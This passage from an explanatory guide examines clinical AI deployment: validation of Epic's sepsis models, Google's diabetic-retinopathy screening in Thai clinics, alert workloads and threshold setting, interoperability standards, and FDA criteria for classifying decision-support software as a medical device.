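Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came from a disagreement over what the model should predict. Singh explained in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and set its onset at the time a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. A model trained this way predicts when clinicians will recognise sepsis, but the patients who most need a warning are those whose sepsis clinicians overlook. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of federal health agencies and excluded scores from after clinicians had intervened. Singh accepted that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong under its own definition.

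Sepsis has no single definitive test, so researchers identify it from combinations of entries in the medical record. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, applied three common definitions to the same 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts. They found 5,832 cases with Sepsis-3, the definition most researchers use, 3,881 with the one that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses for surveillance, and 2,366 with one based on Medicare's quality measure. The median time from arrival to onset was 4.1, 1.7 and 5.8 hours respectively. The second version of Epic's model had an AUROC of 0.89, 0.85 and 0.94 against these definitions, using the same scores each time. A hospital should therefore choose a definition that suits the decision before it looks at any results.

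Some of these definitions depend on clinicians having suspected the condition. In most studies, a patient counts as a case of Sepsis-3 only if they had both a culture and antibiotics. If clinicians miss a patient's sepsis and order neither, the patient counts as not having had it, and a correct alert counts as a false positive.

### Scores from before anyone acted

Kamran and colleagues estimated how much the first model added to what clinicians already suspected. They measured its performance on 77,582 hospitalisations three times, each time discarding more of the later scores.

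| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the criteria and before any order that suggested treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The sepsis model did no better than guessing when judged only on scores that could have given a clinician new information. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024) that some of the model's data probably encoded clinicians' suspicion of sepsis. The order for a blood culture mattered most. When the team discarded only the scores that came after that order, the AUROC was 0.53.

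Early scores may also be worse simply because the record contains less information. Patients had a median of 22 orders on file when treatment began and 79 when they met the criteria. To separate the two effects, the team built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. So a good part of the Epic model's drop, perhaps more than half, may have come from working with earlier and sparser data. That matters to someone trying to build a better model, but clinicians using this one would have received the same poor early scores either way.

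*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined live alerts in two county emergency departments in Houston, using 145,885 encounters from 2023. In 2,253 of these, the patient had sepsis and the model raised an alert. Half of those alerts came after sepsis had begun, and the median lead time was zero minutes. Some of the delay may have occurred because the alert appeared only when somebody opened the patient's chart. The alerts may also have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that the study used to identify sepsis.

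The first model had some good results at MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland. Emergency patients whose clinicians could see its warnings got antibiotics faster and spent more days alive and out of hospital than patients who had usual care. This doesn't contradict the findings from Michigan and Houston, because a warning that arrives after the doctor has thought of sepsis can still speed up treatment if it prompts somebody to fetch the drug.

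### The missing blood count in version 2

The second version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2022, uses gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before it. Each hospital can train it on data from its own past patients. It is more accurate than the first version and depends much less on clinicians having already acted. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it at four American health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026). When they left out scores from after the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03.

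Dutta and colleagues likewise saw no drop in AUROC on the Sepsis-3 definition when they stopped at the first culture or antibiotic order. When they stopped at the first lactate order, however, it fell from 0.89 to 0.75. They put little weight on this result, but it suggests that the model may still depend partly on clinicians' suspicion. Its inputs still include medicines and procedures.

The larger remaining problem is that a patient's blood count may not have arrived yet. Epic found that scores in a patient's first hour varied a great deal when no blood count was available, and it advises hospitals to discard those scores. Wong and colleagues followed this advice, so they excluded every patient who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count by then. They set the threshold at each health system to catch 60% of the remaining cases, so the share caught is below 60% if the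 excluded patients count as missed.

| Health system | Sepsis cases excluded | Share of all sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 30.1% | 42% |
| MetroHealth | 20.0% | 48% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 15.4% | 51% |
| Emory Healthcare | 9.8% | 54% |

The last column is simple arithmetic rather than a finding of the study (for Michigan, 60% of the 69.9% who remained). It may overstate the harm, since patients septic within an hour of arriving are often plainly ill, and a doctor may notice without a tool. But a hospital would not learn from the AUROC alone that, at Michigan, the tool had no usable score for nearly a third of sepsis patients before their sepsis began.

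A hospital can measure how often its blood counts come back within an hour and try to shorten the wait, but a better algorithm won't make the laboratory faster. Until results come back sooner, nurses need another way to screen patients as they arrive.

### Google's eye-screening tool in Thailand

Data can also arrive on time but be too poor to use. Google developed a deep-learning system that checks photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can blind people with diabetes. In Thailand, nurses took these photographs in local clinics and sent them to eye specialists. According to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*, confirming the disease could take up to ten weeks, while Google's system was designed to give a result in ten minutes.

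For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues spent eight months visiting 11 clinics in two provinces, observing and interviewing nurses. The system was trained on high-quality photographs, and its designers set it to reject images below a certain quality rather than risk a wrong answer. Nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of their images.

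If the system rejected a patient's image, the study's original rules required the patient to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. This was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. It frustrated nurses who thought the eye looked healthy. They tried retaking the photograph or editing it so that the system would accept it, and sometimes lost time without getting a result.

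The internet connection caused further delay because the system graded images on distant servers. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since six in the morning and that the clinic had screened only ten of them in its first two hours.

The team changed how refused images were handled. As Beede (2020) explained in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, eye specialists began to review these images alongside the patient's records before deciding whether the patient needed to travel. This change did not require better lighting or a more tolerant model, though either might also have helped.

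The model itself was 94.7% accurate for disease that threatens sight when Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues tested it on 7,651 patients in Thailand's national screening programme (*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*). Google Research has since reported more than a million screenings with partners in India, Thailand and Australia.

Google's refusal of poor images and Epic's advice to discard early scores are both based on the idea that giving no answer is better than giving an unreliable one. That is often right, but patients without a result still need care. Before launch, a hospital should run the tool on a few hundred ordinary cases from its busiest site, count how many get no output, and decide who will assess those patients and how soon.

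### Why results differ between hospitals

A model's accuracy at one hospital is a poor guide to its accuracy at another. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) gathered independent tests of Epic's first sepsis model from 11 sites. The pooled AUROC was 0.65, and the site values ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, all below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

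Nine of those results come from a single study of more than 800,000 encounters. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals that had more sepsis and more patients with cancer or several conditions. The AUROC was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where sepsis was most common (about 12% of encounters), and 0.72 at the two where sepsis was least common (4.0% and 4.8%).

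The AUROC is probably lower where sepsis is more common because the patients without sepsis are sicker there. Prevalence alone doesn't lower the AUROC, which compares patients who have sepsis with patients who don't. In a small community hospital, a man with a fast pulse and an abnormal blood count stands out. On a cancer ward, half the patients may look like that because of their disease or chemotherapy, so the same readings are less useful for identifying the one with an infection. Dutta and colleagues found a similar pattern within a single health system, where version 2 separated patients best in the emergency department and worst in intensive care.

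Hospitals and wards also differ in when data become available. One hospital's laboratory returns a blood count in 30 minutes and another's takes 90. Nurses on some wards record breathing rates every hour, while nurses on others record them once a shift.

Local training can correct for some of this. At Mass General Brigham, Epic supplied the model's structure, list of inputs and training settings. The hospital's team matched each input to the corresponding entry in its own records, then trained the model on about 250,000 encounters from early 2023. A model trained this way can learn that a fast pulse is less informative among patients who are already very ill, or that a particular laboratory result tends to come late.

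Training a model on local data cannot supply a measurement that nobody has taken yet. The model can also pick up local habits. If doctors at one hospital order lactate only when they are nearly sure of sepsis, the model may come to rely on those orders. A small hospital may have too few cases to train on, and if any hospital changes its laboratory or admission routine, its model will still be fitted to the old one.

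It is also unclear how much local training improved Epic's model. All four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study had trained version 2 on their own patients' data, and its accuracy still varied considerably between them. Version 2 performed better than version 1 at all four, but Epic had also changed the algorithm and the definition of sepsis, and no site tested version 2 without local training.

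### What FHIR and CDS Hooks do

A tool from an outside company has to read data from the record system and send advice back to it. Two standards from HL7, an international organisation that sets rules for exchanging health data, make this easier.

FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) defines standard formats for items such as a patient, a laboratory result or a prescription, and a standard way for one program to request them from another. A sepsis tool could request a patient's latest white-cell count and receive the number, its unit, a code for the type of test and the relevant times. Without a shared format, the company that makes the tool might have to write a new connection for every hospital.

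CDS Hooks lets the record system call an outside tool when a clinician does something specific, such as opening a patient's record or signing an order. The record system sends details of the patient and the event, usually with some FHIR data. The tool returns a "card", a short message that can include a suggested order or a link, and the clinician reads it without leaving the record.

Both standards only transfer data that already exist. If the laboratory hasn't finished the blood count, a correct FHIR request returns nothing or yesterday's result. FHIR has separate fields for when a measurement applied to the patient and when the result became available. The list of inputs requires both times, but a hospital may record only one.

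A shared data format also doesn't guarantee that an entry means the same thing at every hospital. Someone has to match local codes to the model's inputs and decide how to interpret empty fields. At Mass General Brigham, the team took a blank oxygen entry to mean that the patient was breathing room air. That is reasonable if nurses reliably record oxygen whenever they give it. If they often forget, the rule would make some of the sickest patients appear to be breathing without extra oxygen, even though every message complied with the standard.

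If a hook runs the tool only when a clinician opens the record, the tool can't warn anyone about a patient whose record stays closed. On a busy night, that may be a patient the staff have overlooked.

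## Budgeting clinicians' time and setting the alert threshold

Even if a tool's data arrive on time, staff need time to answer its alerts. Before launch, a hospital can estimate how many alerts the tool will raise each day and how many staff hours they will take. It can then raise or lower the alert threshold to fit the hours its staff have available.

### How much time clinicians have

The average visit to a health worker lasts 19.2 minutes, according to *Global health worker visit time variation*, a 2026 review that pooled 166 studies. The average is 21.5 minutes in high-income countries and 8.6 in low-income ones. Visits to general practitioners average 13.4 minutes.

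The electronic health record already takes up much of clinicians' time with patients. *Electronic Health Record Time Allocation Among Primary Care Clinicians* reports observations of 23 clinicians at the US Veterans Health Administration during 211 visits. In-person visits lasted 23.9 minutes on average, and clinicians spent 35% of that time, about eight minutes, working in the record. A tool that takes two minutes to read and answer would use about an eighth of the remaining time. The share of time spent in the record ranged from nearly 20% to over 50% among clinicians, so a tool that suits the average clinician may take too much time for some.

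Hospital staff have little spare time. *Quantifying and Visualizing Emergency Physician Workflow*, a July 2026 study of 20 emergency physicians, found that they spent more than a third of each shift at a computer, and another one to two hours on it after the shift. In Britain, resident doctors (qualified doctors still in training) spend four hours on administration for every hour with patients, according to *Time Allocation in Clinical Training (TACT)*. Nurses may be even busier than doctors, although hospitals sometimes send alerts to nurses because the doctors are busy. In a Saudi study, *Time Burden of Electronic Medical Records on Nurses and Physicians*, nurses spent 5.43 hours per shift using electronic records and doctors spent 4.34.

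### The alerts they already get

*Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates* (Viswanadham, Jones and colleagues, 2026) covers 512 primary-care clinicians at a New York health system, who received 2.85 million alerts over two separate years, the later one ending in June 2022. They saw an average of 6.48 alerts per visit and acted on 14.65% of them. They were slightly less likely to act as the working day went on. In another study, *Behavioral Phenotypes in Electronic Health Record Use by Primary Care Providers*, primary-care doctors averaged 11.8 appointments on a clinic day. A doctor who matched the averages from both studies would see about 76 alerts a day and act on about 11.

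Dismissing an alert takes much less time than investigating one. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a count of 53,106 interruptive alerts a month among inpatients at one large health system, which took up about 71 hours of staff time. That is roughly five seconds per alert, enough to close a window but not to examine a patient. At that rate, dismissing 50 alerts would take about four minutes, while investigating them at five minutes each would take more than four hours. A hospital that budgets only for dismissals will have far too few staff if clinicians investigate the alerts.

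Before adding a tool, a hospital can often save clinicians some time by removing old alerts. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* examined 3.7 million interruptive alerts at one institution in the first half of 2023. Of 1,500 different alerts, eleven accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Staff overrode those eleven about 95% of the time and the others about 75%. In *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, 55% of doctors said they dismissed alerts without reading them. The researchers removed two types of alert, about 13,000 messages a month, and found no significant change in what doctors prescribed.

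High override rates are avoidable. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covered an alert for patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts (37%). The rate was 60% for patients who had taken such painkillers before and 4% for the rest. Clinicians may have reasoned that a patient who had already tolerated the drug could take it again. If so, the hospital could review whether the alert should fire for those patients.

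An override rate alone can't show that staff have alert fatigue, because clinicians may be right to dismiss an alert. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that gave a working definition of alert fatigue. They recommend measuring it as a significant, lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. To do that, a hospital has to record how staff respond to its existing alerts before it adds new ones.

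### From patients to alerts to hours

Three short formulas give the workload:

- Correct alerts a day = patients a day × prevalence × sensitivity
- False alerts a day = patients a day × (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)
- Staff hours a day = all alerts a day × minutes per alert ÷ 60

Wong and colleagues' 2026 validation of the second version of Epic's sepsis model provides real figures for budgeting clinicians' time and setting the alert threshold. It covered 227,091 encounters at four American health systems and used, for each system, the threshold that caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis. According to Epic, 731 hospitals were using this version by August 2025.

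The University of Michigan had 32,642 encounters over 120 days, about 272 a day. Sepsis occurred in 4.1% of them, or 11.2 a day, and the tool flagged 60% of those, or 6.7. Its specificity was 83%, so it also flagged 17% of the 261 encounters a day without sepsis, adding 44 false alerts. That makes 51 alerts a day, 7 of them correct. If a nurse spends five minutes on each, the alerts take 4.3 hours a day, or about 38 minutes for each patient with sepsis the tool finds.

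| Health system | Encounters a day | Share with sepsis | Specificity | First alerts a day | Correct alerts a day | Staff hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 272 | 4.1% | 83% | 51 | 7 | 4.3 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 68 | 6.4% | 88% | 10 | 3 | 0.9 |
| Emory Healthcare (six hospitals) | 892 | 3.5% | 94% | 70 | 18 | 5.8 |
| MetroHealth | 270 | 1.8% | 96% | 13 | 3 | 1.1 |

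Wong and colleagues did not publish daily figures, so those in the table are estimates based on their dates, patient counts and rounded specificities. Michigan and MetroHealth had almost the same number of encounters a day, but the tool would take up nearly four times as much staff time at Michigan.

The result depends heavily on the assumed five minutes per alert. Michigan's alerts take 51 minutes a day if a nurse glances at each record for a minute, and almost 13 hours if a doctor spends 15 minutes with each patient. A hospital can replace the assumption by timing a few clinicians as they answer sample alerts. The timing should include what Modi (2026), in *When AI Becomes Extra Work*, calls "verification work", which means checking the data behind the alert, acknowledging it and recording whether one agrees, even when the clinician has already made up their mind. This work is easy to leave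 out of an estimate, though Modi's article is an opinion piece with no measurements of its own.

### Why one model needs different thresholds

The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan, 29 at Oregon, 35 at MetroHealth and 37 at Emory, on a scale from 0 to 100. The score ranks patients by risk but is not a probability. Dutta and colleagues point out that a score of 60 at Mass General Brigham did not mean a 60% risk of sepsis. Each health system had also trained the model on its own patients, so there is no reason to expect a score of 14 to indicate the same risk everywhere.

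The patients differed too. At Emory, 71.5% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 38.9% at Michigan. Sepsis is harder to predict when it begins later, in a patient already in hospital with another serious illness. This is probably one reason Michigan needed a lower threshold to catch 60% of cases.

Length of stay probably adds to the difference. The model scores each patient every 15 minutes, and one score above the threshold is enough to flag them. The median patient had 93 scores at Michigan and 11 at MetroHealth, so a typical Michigan patient without sepsis had many more chances to set off a false alert.

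With MetroHealth's threshold of 35, Michigan's staff would have had fewer alerts, but the tool would have missed more than the 40% of cases it missed at a threshold of 14. A hospital therefore can't copy another hospital's threshold, even if both use the same product.

A single threshold may not suit every patient, even within one health system. Dutta and colleagues found that the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity was 9 for all encounters and 18 for patients admitted through the emergency department. At 9, the tool would have flagged 21.2% of encounters, or about 250 patients a day across nine hospitals. At five minutes each, that is 21 hours of work a day. At 18, it would still have flagged 35.7% of the patients admitted through the emergency department.

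This way of choosing a threshold, called the Youden method, gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight. Because sepsis occurred in only 2.9% of encounters, equal weight means accepting up to 33 extra false alerts to catch one more case, regardless of whether clinicians have time to answer them.

### Good AUROCs, mostly false alerts

The model's AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 at the four health systems, but only 13% to 26% of its alerts were correct. The first version did worse, with 7% to 14% of alerts correct at the same sensitivity.

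MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but Oregon had the highest positive predictive value. Sepsis was rarer at MetroHealth, so an alert there was less likely to be correct. An alert multiplies the odds that a patient has sepsis by sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity), which at MetroHealth was 0.60 ÷ 0.04, or 15. The odds there were about 1 to 55 before an alert and 15 to 55 afterwards, a probability of 21%. At Oregon an alert multiplied the odds by only 5, but they started at about 1 to 15 and rose to 5 to 15, a probability of 25%.

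Michigan had neither advantage. The starting odds were 1 to 23, and an alert multiplied them by about 3.5, so 13% of alerts were correct. For half of Michigan's alerts to be correct at the same sensitivity, specificity would have to rise from 83% to more than 97%. Raising the threshold may not make half the alerts correct. At Mass General Brigham, the positive predictive value never passed 50%, even at scores that few patients reached.

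### Counting patients or counting scores

These figures count each patient once, however many times the tool would have alerted staff about them. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with one that follows the scores hour by hour. Researchers at Tufts Medicine, a group of three hospitals around Boston, applied both methods to 31,951 hospitalisations, 1,049 of them with sepsis. The hospitals were running version 2 silently, without training it on their own data. The researchers used a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation.

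For the per-patient analysis, the team took the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, or the highest score of the whole stay if the patient never had sepsis. For the per-prediction analysis, it started two hours after admission and, every hour, took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight.

| | Per patient | Per prediction |
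|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Positive predictive value | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alerts for each correct one | 6 | 24 |

Suppose a woman spends five days in hospital. Her score passes 25 on Monday and again on Tuesday, both times because she is in pain and her pulse is fast. On Thursday it passes 25 again, and three hours later she develops sepsis. Her nurses have to respond to all three alerts, but the per-patient analysis counts one correct alert and ignores those on Monday and Tuesday.

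The per-patient method is also biased, because it uses eight hours of data for patients who get sepsis and the whole stay for everyone else. Its sensitivity and specificity therefore cover different lengths of time, and Tuttle and colleagues argue that an AUROC built from the two doesn't correspond to any decision a clinician makes. Most patients without sepsis also went home quickly, after a median of 4.7 hours, which left little time for a false alert.

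The AUROC of 0.62 is unusually low, however. Wong and colleagues found 0.75 to 0.86 when they scored individual predictions over the next four hours, and Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 over eight. Both studies used locally trained models. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated an AUROC for each hour of the stay and averaged them, so giving higher scores to new arrivals, who are at the greatest risk, did not raise the result. That probably explains part of the difference. This test is demanding but fair for a nurse who wants to know which patient currently on the ward needs attention.

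The relevant time window depends on what staff will do with the alert. In the four-system study, staff would have to evaluate 24 to 69 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within four hours, 21 to 35 for one within 12 hours, and 4 to 8 for one at any time in the stay. The four-hour figure is relevant if an alert sends a doctor to the bedside at once, but the hospital can use the figure for the whole stay if the alert only puts the patient on a watchlist.

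The total number of alerts also doesn't show how they are distributed across patient groups. At Tufts, patients over 69 accounted for about a quarter of hospitalisations but about 60% of the patients flagged, as calculated from the published sensitivities and specificities. The tool flagged roughly a third of that age group. A threshold that is manageable for the hospital as a whole might therefore produce too many alerts for staff on a ward for older patients.

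### Muting repeat alerts

The model runs every 15 minutes, so a patient whose score stays above the threshold for eight hours could set off 32 alerts. Some form of muting is almost unavoidable, and Wong and colleagues recommend that hospitals use it. In their simulation, silencing further alerts about a patient for eight hours after the first substantially reduced the total at all four health systems but did not make the alerts more accurate.

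Tuttle and colleagues also tested an eight-hour mute, and the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to chance. They think early false alerts silenced later, correct ones. The timing at Tufts fits that explanation. In the first two hours of a stay, 13.6% of scores reached the threshold, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% later, and 72.4% of sepsis cases began within the first 12 hours.

For example, a man arrives at 10:00 with a broken hip and a fast pulse, and the tool raises an alert. The nurse sees that he is in pain, finds no sign of infection and dismisses it. At 15:00 he has a fever and his blood pressure is falling. His score passes the threshold again, but his alerts are muted until 18:00, so the staff aren't notified. He meets the criteria for sepsis at 17:00.

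The two studies are compatible because one measured the number of alerts and the other measured how well the remaining alerts identified patients about to develop sepsis. The fall to 0.53 may exaggerate the harm in practice, because staff had already received one alert about each muted patient. If they responded to it by rechecking the patient every two hours, they might not need a second, but if they dismissed it without acting, muting removes their next warning.

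A hospital could shorten the mute period, or let an alert through when the score rises well above the level that triggered the first alert. Neither study tested these rules, but a hospital can test them on its own stored scores by counting how many alerts remain under each rule and how many sepsis patients would have had their last useful alert silenced.

### Choosing a threshold when staff can answer only so many

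Choosing a threshold means deciding how many false alerts are worth accepting to find one more patient. Net benefit puts that judgement into a formula. In the form given in *Preparing for the bedside*, a study of a model for postpartum depression, it is:

net benefit = (correct alerts ÷ n) − (false alerts ÷ n) × P ÷ (1 − P)

Here n is the number of patients and P is the lowest risk at which a clinician would act. If clinicians would check 10 patients to find one with sepsis, P is 10%, and each false alert counts one-ninth as much as a correct one. If they would check only five, P is 20%, and each false alert counts a quarter as much.

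Michigan's tool would raise about 25 correct alerts and 163 false ones per 1,000 encounters. With P at 10%, the net benefit is 25 − 163 ÷ 9, or about 7 per 1,000, which is equivalent to finding seven patients with sepsis and raising no false alerts. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) explains net benefit the same way, equating a rise of 0.01 with one more correct positive per 100 people. With P at 20%, the net benefit is 25 − 163 ÷ 4, or about −16 per 1,000, so the hospital would do better without the tool.

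Hoessly (2026) shows in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* that net benefit is positive whenever the positive predictive value is higher than P, which gives a quicker way to check its sign. Michigan's positive predictive value of 13% therefore gives a positive net benefit when P is 10% but a negative one when P is 20%. A tool also has to beat checking everybody, which it does when the risk among unflagged patients is below P. At Michigan that risk was about 2%, below both values of P. Dutta and colleagues found a net benefit only when P was low, meaning that clinicians would have to accept many false alerts.

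The formula assumes that staff respond to every alert. The next table shows a hypothetical hospital where clinicians are willing to check 20 patients to find one with sepsis, so each false alert counts one-nineteenth as much as a correct one. The last three columns give the net benefit per day. When there are too many alerts to answer, staff take them in the order they arrive, without knowing which are correct.

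| Threshold | Alerts a day | Correct alerts | Staff answer all | Staff can answer 20 | Staff can answer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 | 7 | 4.7 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Middle | 20 | 5 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 1.7 |
| High | 8 | 3 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

With unlimited staff, the low threshold is best. If staff can answer only 20 alerts, the low threshold becomes the worst of the three, because they answer whichever 20 come up and miss most of the patients the tool correctly flagged. If they can answer only eight, the high threshold is best.

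Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, call the benefit that remains under such a limit the "realized net benefit" and give formulas for calculating it before launch. One example is a model for admission to intensive care when only three beds are free. They also show how a hospital can recover some of the lost benefit by making the limit more flexible, for instance by converting surgical beds for patients at very high risk. False positives then carry a higher penalty, since each one takes a bed from surgery. A sepsis team might similarly call in a second nurse only for scores far above the threshold.

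Ranking patients by score also helps if staff have the whole list at once. A nurse with a morning list of 50 patients can phone the 20 at the top. But sepsis alerts arrive throughout the day, and a nurse can't hold the 9 a.m. alert to see whether a more urgent one comes at noon.

The threshold also needs to keep the average number of alerts below the number clinicians can handle, because daily counts vary. If alerts arrive at random, a threshold that produces an average of 20 a day will produce more than 20 on about 44% of days. To stay within 20 on 95% of days, the average has to be about 14. This calculation still treats the work as more evenly spread over the day than it is, because Wong and colleagues found that alerts were most frequent just after admission.

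Some teams first decide on the workload, then set the alert threshold to match. *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models*, a study of tools for palliative care, based the threshold on the share of patients that staff wanted to flag. It also accounted for clinicians who would have acted without an alert, since a tool can add benefit only where usual care leaves room for improvement.

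*Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, an October 2026 study, reports two ways of setting the alert threshold for a model that predicts death among intensive care patients. To catch 90% of deaths, the model had to flag 37 of every 100 patients in one database and 75 of every 100 in another, which the researchers called impractical. When they instead limited it to flagging 10 of every 100 patients in each database, it caught 52% of deaths in the first and 34% in the second. A fixed workload is therefore safer for the staff, but the hospital has to find out how many patients the tool will miss and decide whether that is acceptable. If it isn't, the hospital can find more staff time or decide not to use the tool.

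### What time pressure does to recommendations

A language model that suggests what to do at a visit may have no numerical threshold, but its suggestions still take up the clinician's time. *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (Avnat, Yanko and colleagues, 2026) tested how time pressure affects the choices of doctors and models. It used a 2017 survey in which 137 primary-care doctors considered two imaginary patients, both smokers with obesity, high blood pressure and high cholesterol. For each patient, the doctors rated how likely they were to discuss each of 12 or 13 preventive measures, such as stopping smoking or screening for bowel cancer. They gave separate ratings for a 40-minute visit and for a 20-minute visit with only five minutes for prevention.

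The researchers gave the same survey to seven language models, each playing 137 doctors of varied ages and experience. For the first patient, the typical number of measures that doctors and models would probably discuss fell from 11.5 in the long visit to 4 in the short one. The expected gain per chosen measure rose from 1.1 to 1.42 years of life, but the total expected gain fell by about half because so few measures were chosen.

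Both groups also became less consistent. On the five-point scale, the typical spread in ratings for the first patient rose from 0.77 to 1.39 among doctors and from 0.40 to 0.55 among the models. The models were more consistent than the doctors throughout, but their choices had a weakness also found in the doctors' choices, sometimes to a greater degree. Advice on diet, exercise and weight can add a good deal to life expectancy, but in short visits only 38% of doctors and 8.8% of simulated doctors gave it priority.

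The researchers then asked the models to improve the doctors' average ratings. The revised choices were modestly better for long visits, but typically no better or slightly worse for short visits, where help would be most useful. Telling the models how long the visit would last brought the short-visit results closest to the doctors' own. Also giving them a target number of measures did not make the choices more efficient.

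This survey asked about two imaginary patients, not real visits. The models dated from 2025, several were small versions, and the researchers told them to follow the guidelines of May 2017. Newer models may choose better. A clinic can test a current model on the clinic's typical cases, using the time its clinicians actually have.

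## Deciding whether the tool is a regulated medical device in the United States

Even a tool with timely data and a manageable number of alerts may need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), depending on whether US law counts it as a medical device. A company that concludes its software isn't a device can sell it without asking the FDA, so a hospital needs to know how the company reached that conclusion.

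### The four conditions

In December 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act took some decision-support software out of the legal definition of a device. To qualify, the software must meet all four of these conditions, which are paraphrased here:

1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment that measures the body.
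2. It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information, either about a patient or general, such as a clinical guideline.
3. It is intended to support or give recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It is intended to let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

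FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these conditions and gives dozens of examples. The guidance is not binding, but it shows which products the agency intends to regulate.

The first two conditions concern the software's inputs. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, while a stream of readings from a wearable glucose monitor is a pattern. The FDA accepts that there is a continuum between the two. Software that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry can stay outside the device definition, but software that looks for deterioration in hourly pulse and oxygen readings is a device, even if the readings come from the electronic health record. A team that adds more frequent vital signs to improve its model could therefore change the software's legal status.

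The third condition covers what the software produces and for whom. A list of options meets it, ranked or unranked, but a "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive" does not. Software that advises patients or their families also fails, because the condition covers only advice to professionals.

For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that makers state what the software is for, which inputs it needs, and how and on whose data they developed and tested it. It also recommends that the output include the relevant facts about the patient and flag any that are missing.

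### A drug reminder, a sepsis score and a language model

The table applies the conditions to three tools, all meant for clinicians.

| Condition | Drug-interaction reminder | Continuous sepsis score with an alert | Language model that proposes one treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No images, signals or patterns | Met | Met with occasional vital signs, probably not with hourly ones | Met if it uses only text and single results |
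| 2. Medical information | Met | As above | Met if it draws on accepted sources |
| 3. Recommendations to a professional | Met | Not met | Not met, but the FDA may choose not to enforce |
| 4. Basis open to review | Met if it shows its source | Not met | Depends on the design and the urgency |
| Result | Not a device | Device | Depends on the use |

The reminder is easy to classify, because the FDA's examples of software that is not a device include drug-interaction and allergy warnings, and a notice that a patient with asthma should not have a certain kind of beta-blocker. The FDA advises makers to link each warning to a current, trusted source. A reminder that uses genetic data needs more care. In the FDA's cancer examples, a doctor can enter the mutation reported by an authorised test without making the software a device, but software that reads the file of genetic variants is a device.

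The sepsis score is clearly a device, because the FDA's examples of devices include software that analyses a patient's information to detect a life-threatening condition, "such as stroke or sepsis", and alerts a professional. It fails the third condition because it gives a specific diagnostic output, and the fourth because the decision is urgent. It would probably still be a device if it showed only a number, without an alert, since the FDA also counts a plain estimate of a patient's cardiovascular risk over the next 24 hours as a device.

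None of the examples mentions a language model, so we have to infer its status from the closest ones. Suppose a family doctor asks a model how to treat a woman's bladder infection, and it recommends one antibiotic. The FDA says it does not intend to enforce its requirements on software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics. If the doctor also uploads a photograph of a rash for interpretation, the model fails the first condition because it is analysing a medical image. If the patient is in an emergency department with suspected sepsis, the model fails the fourth condition because the decision is urgent.

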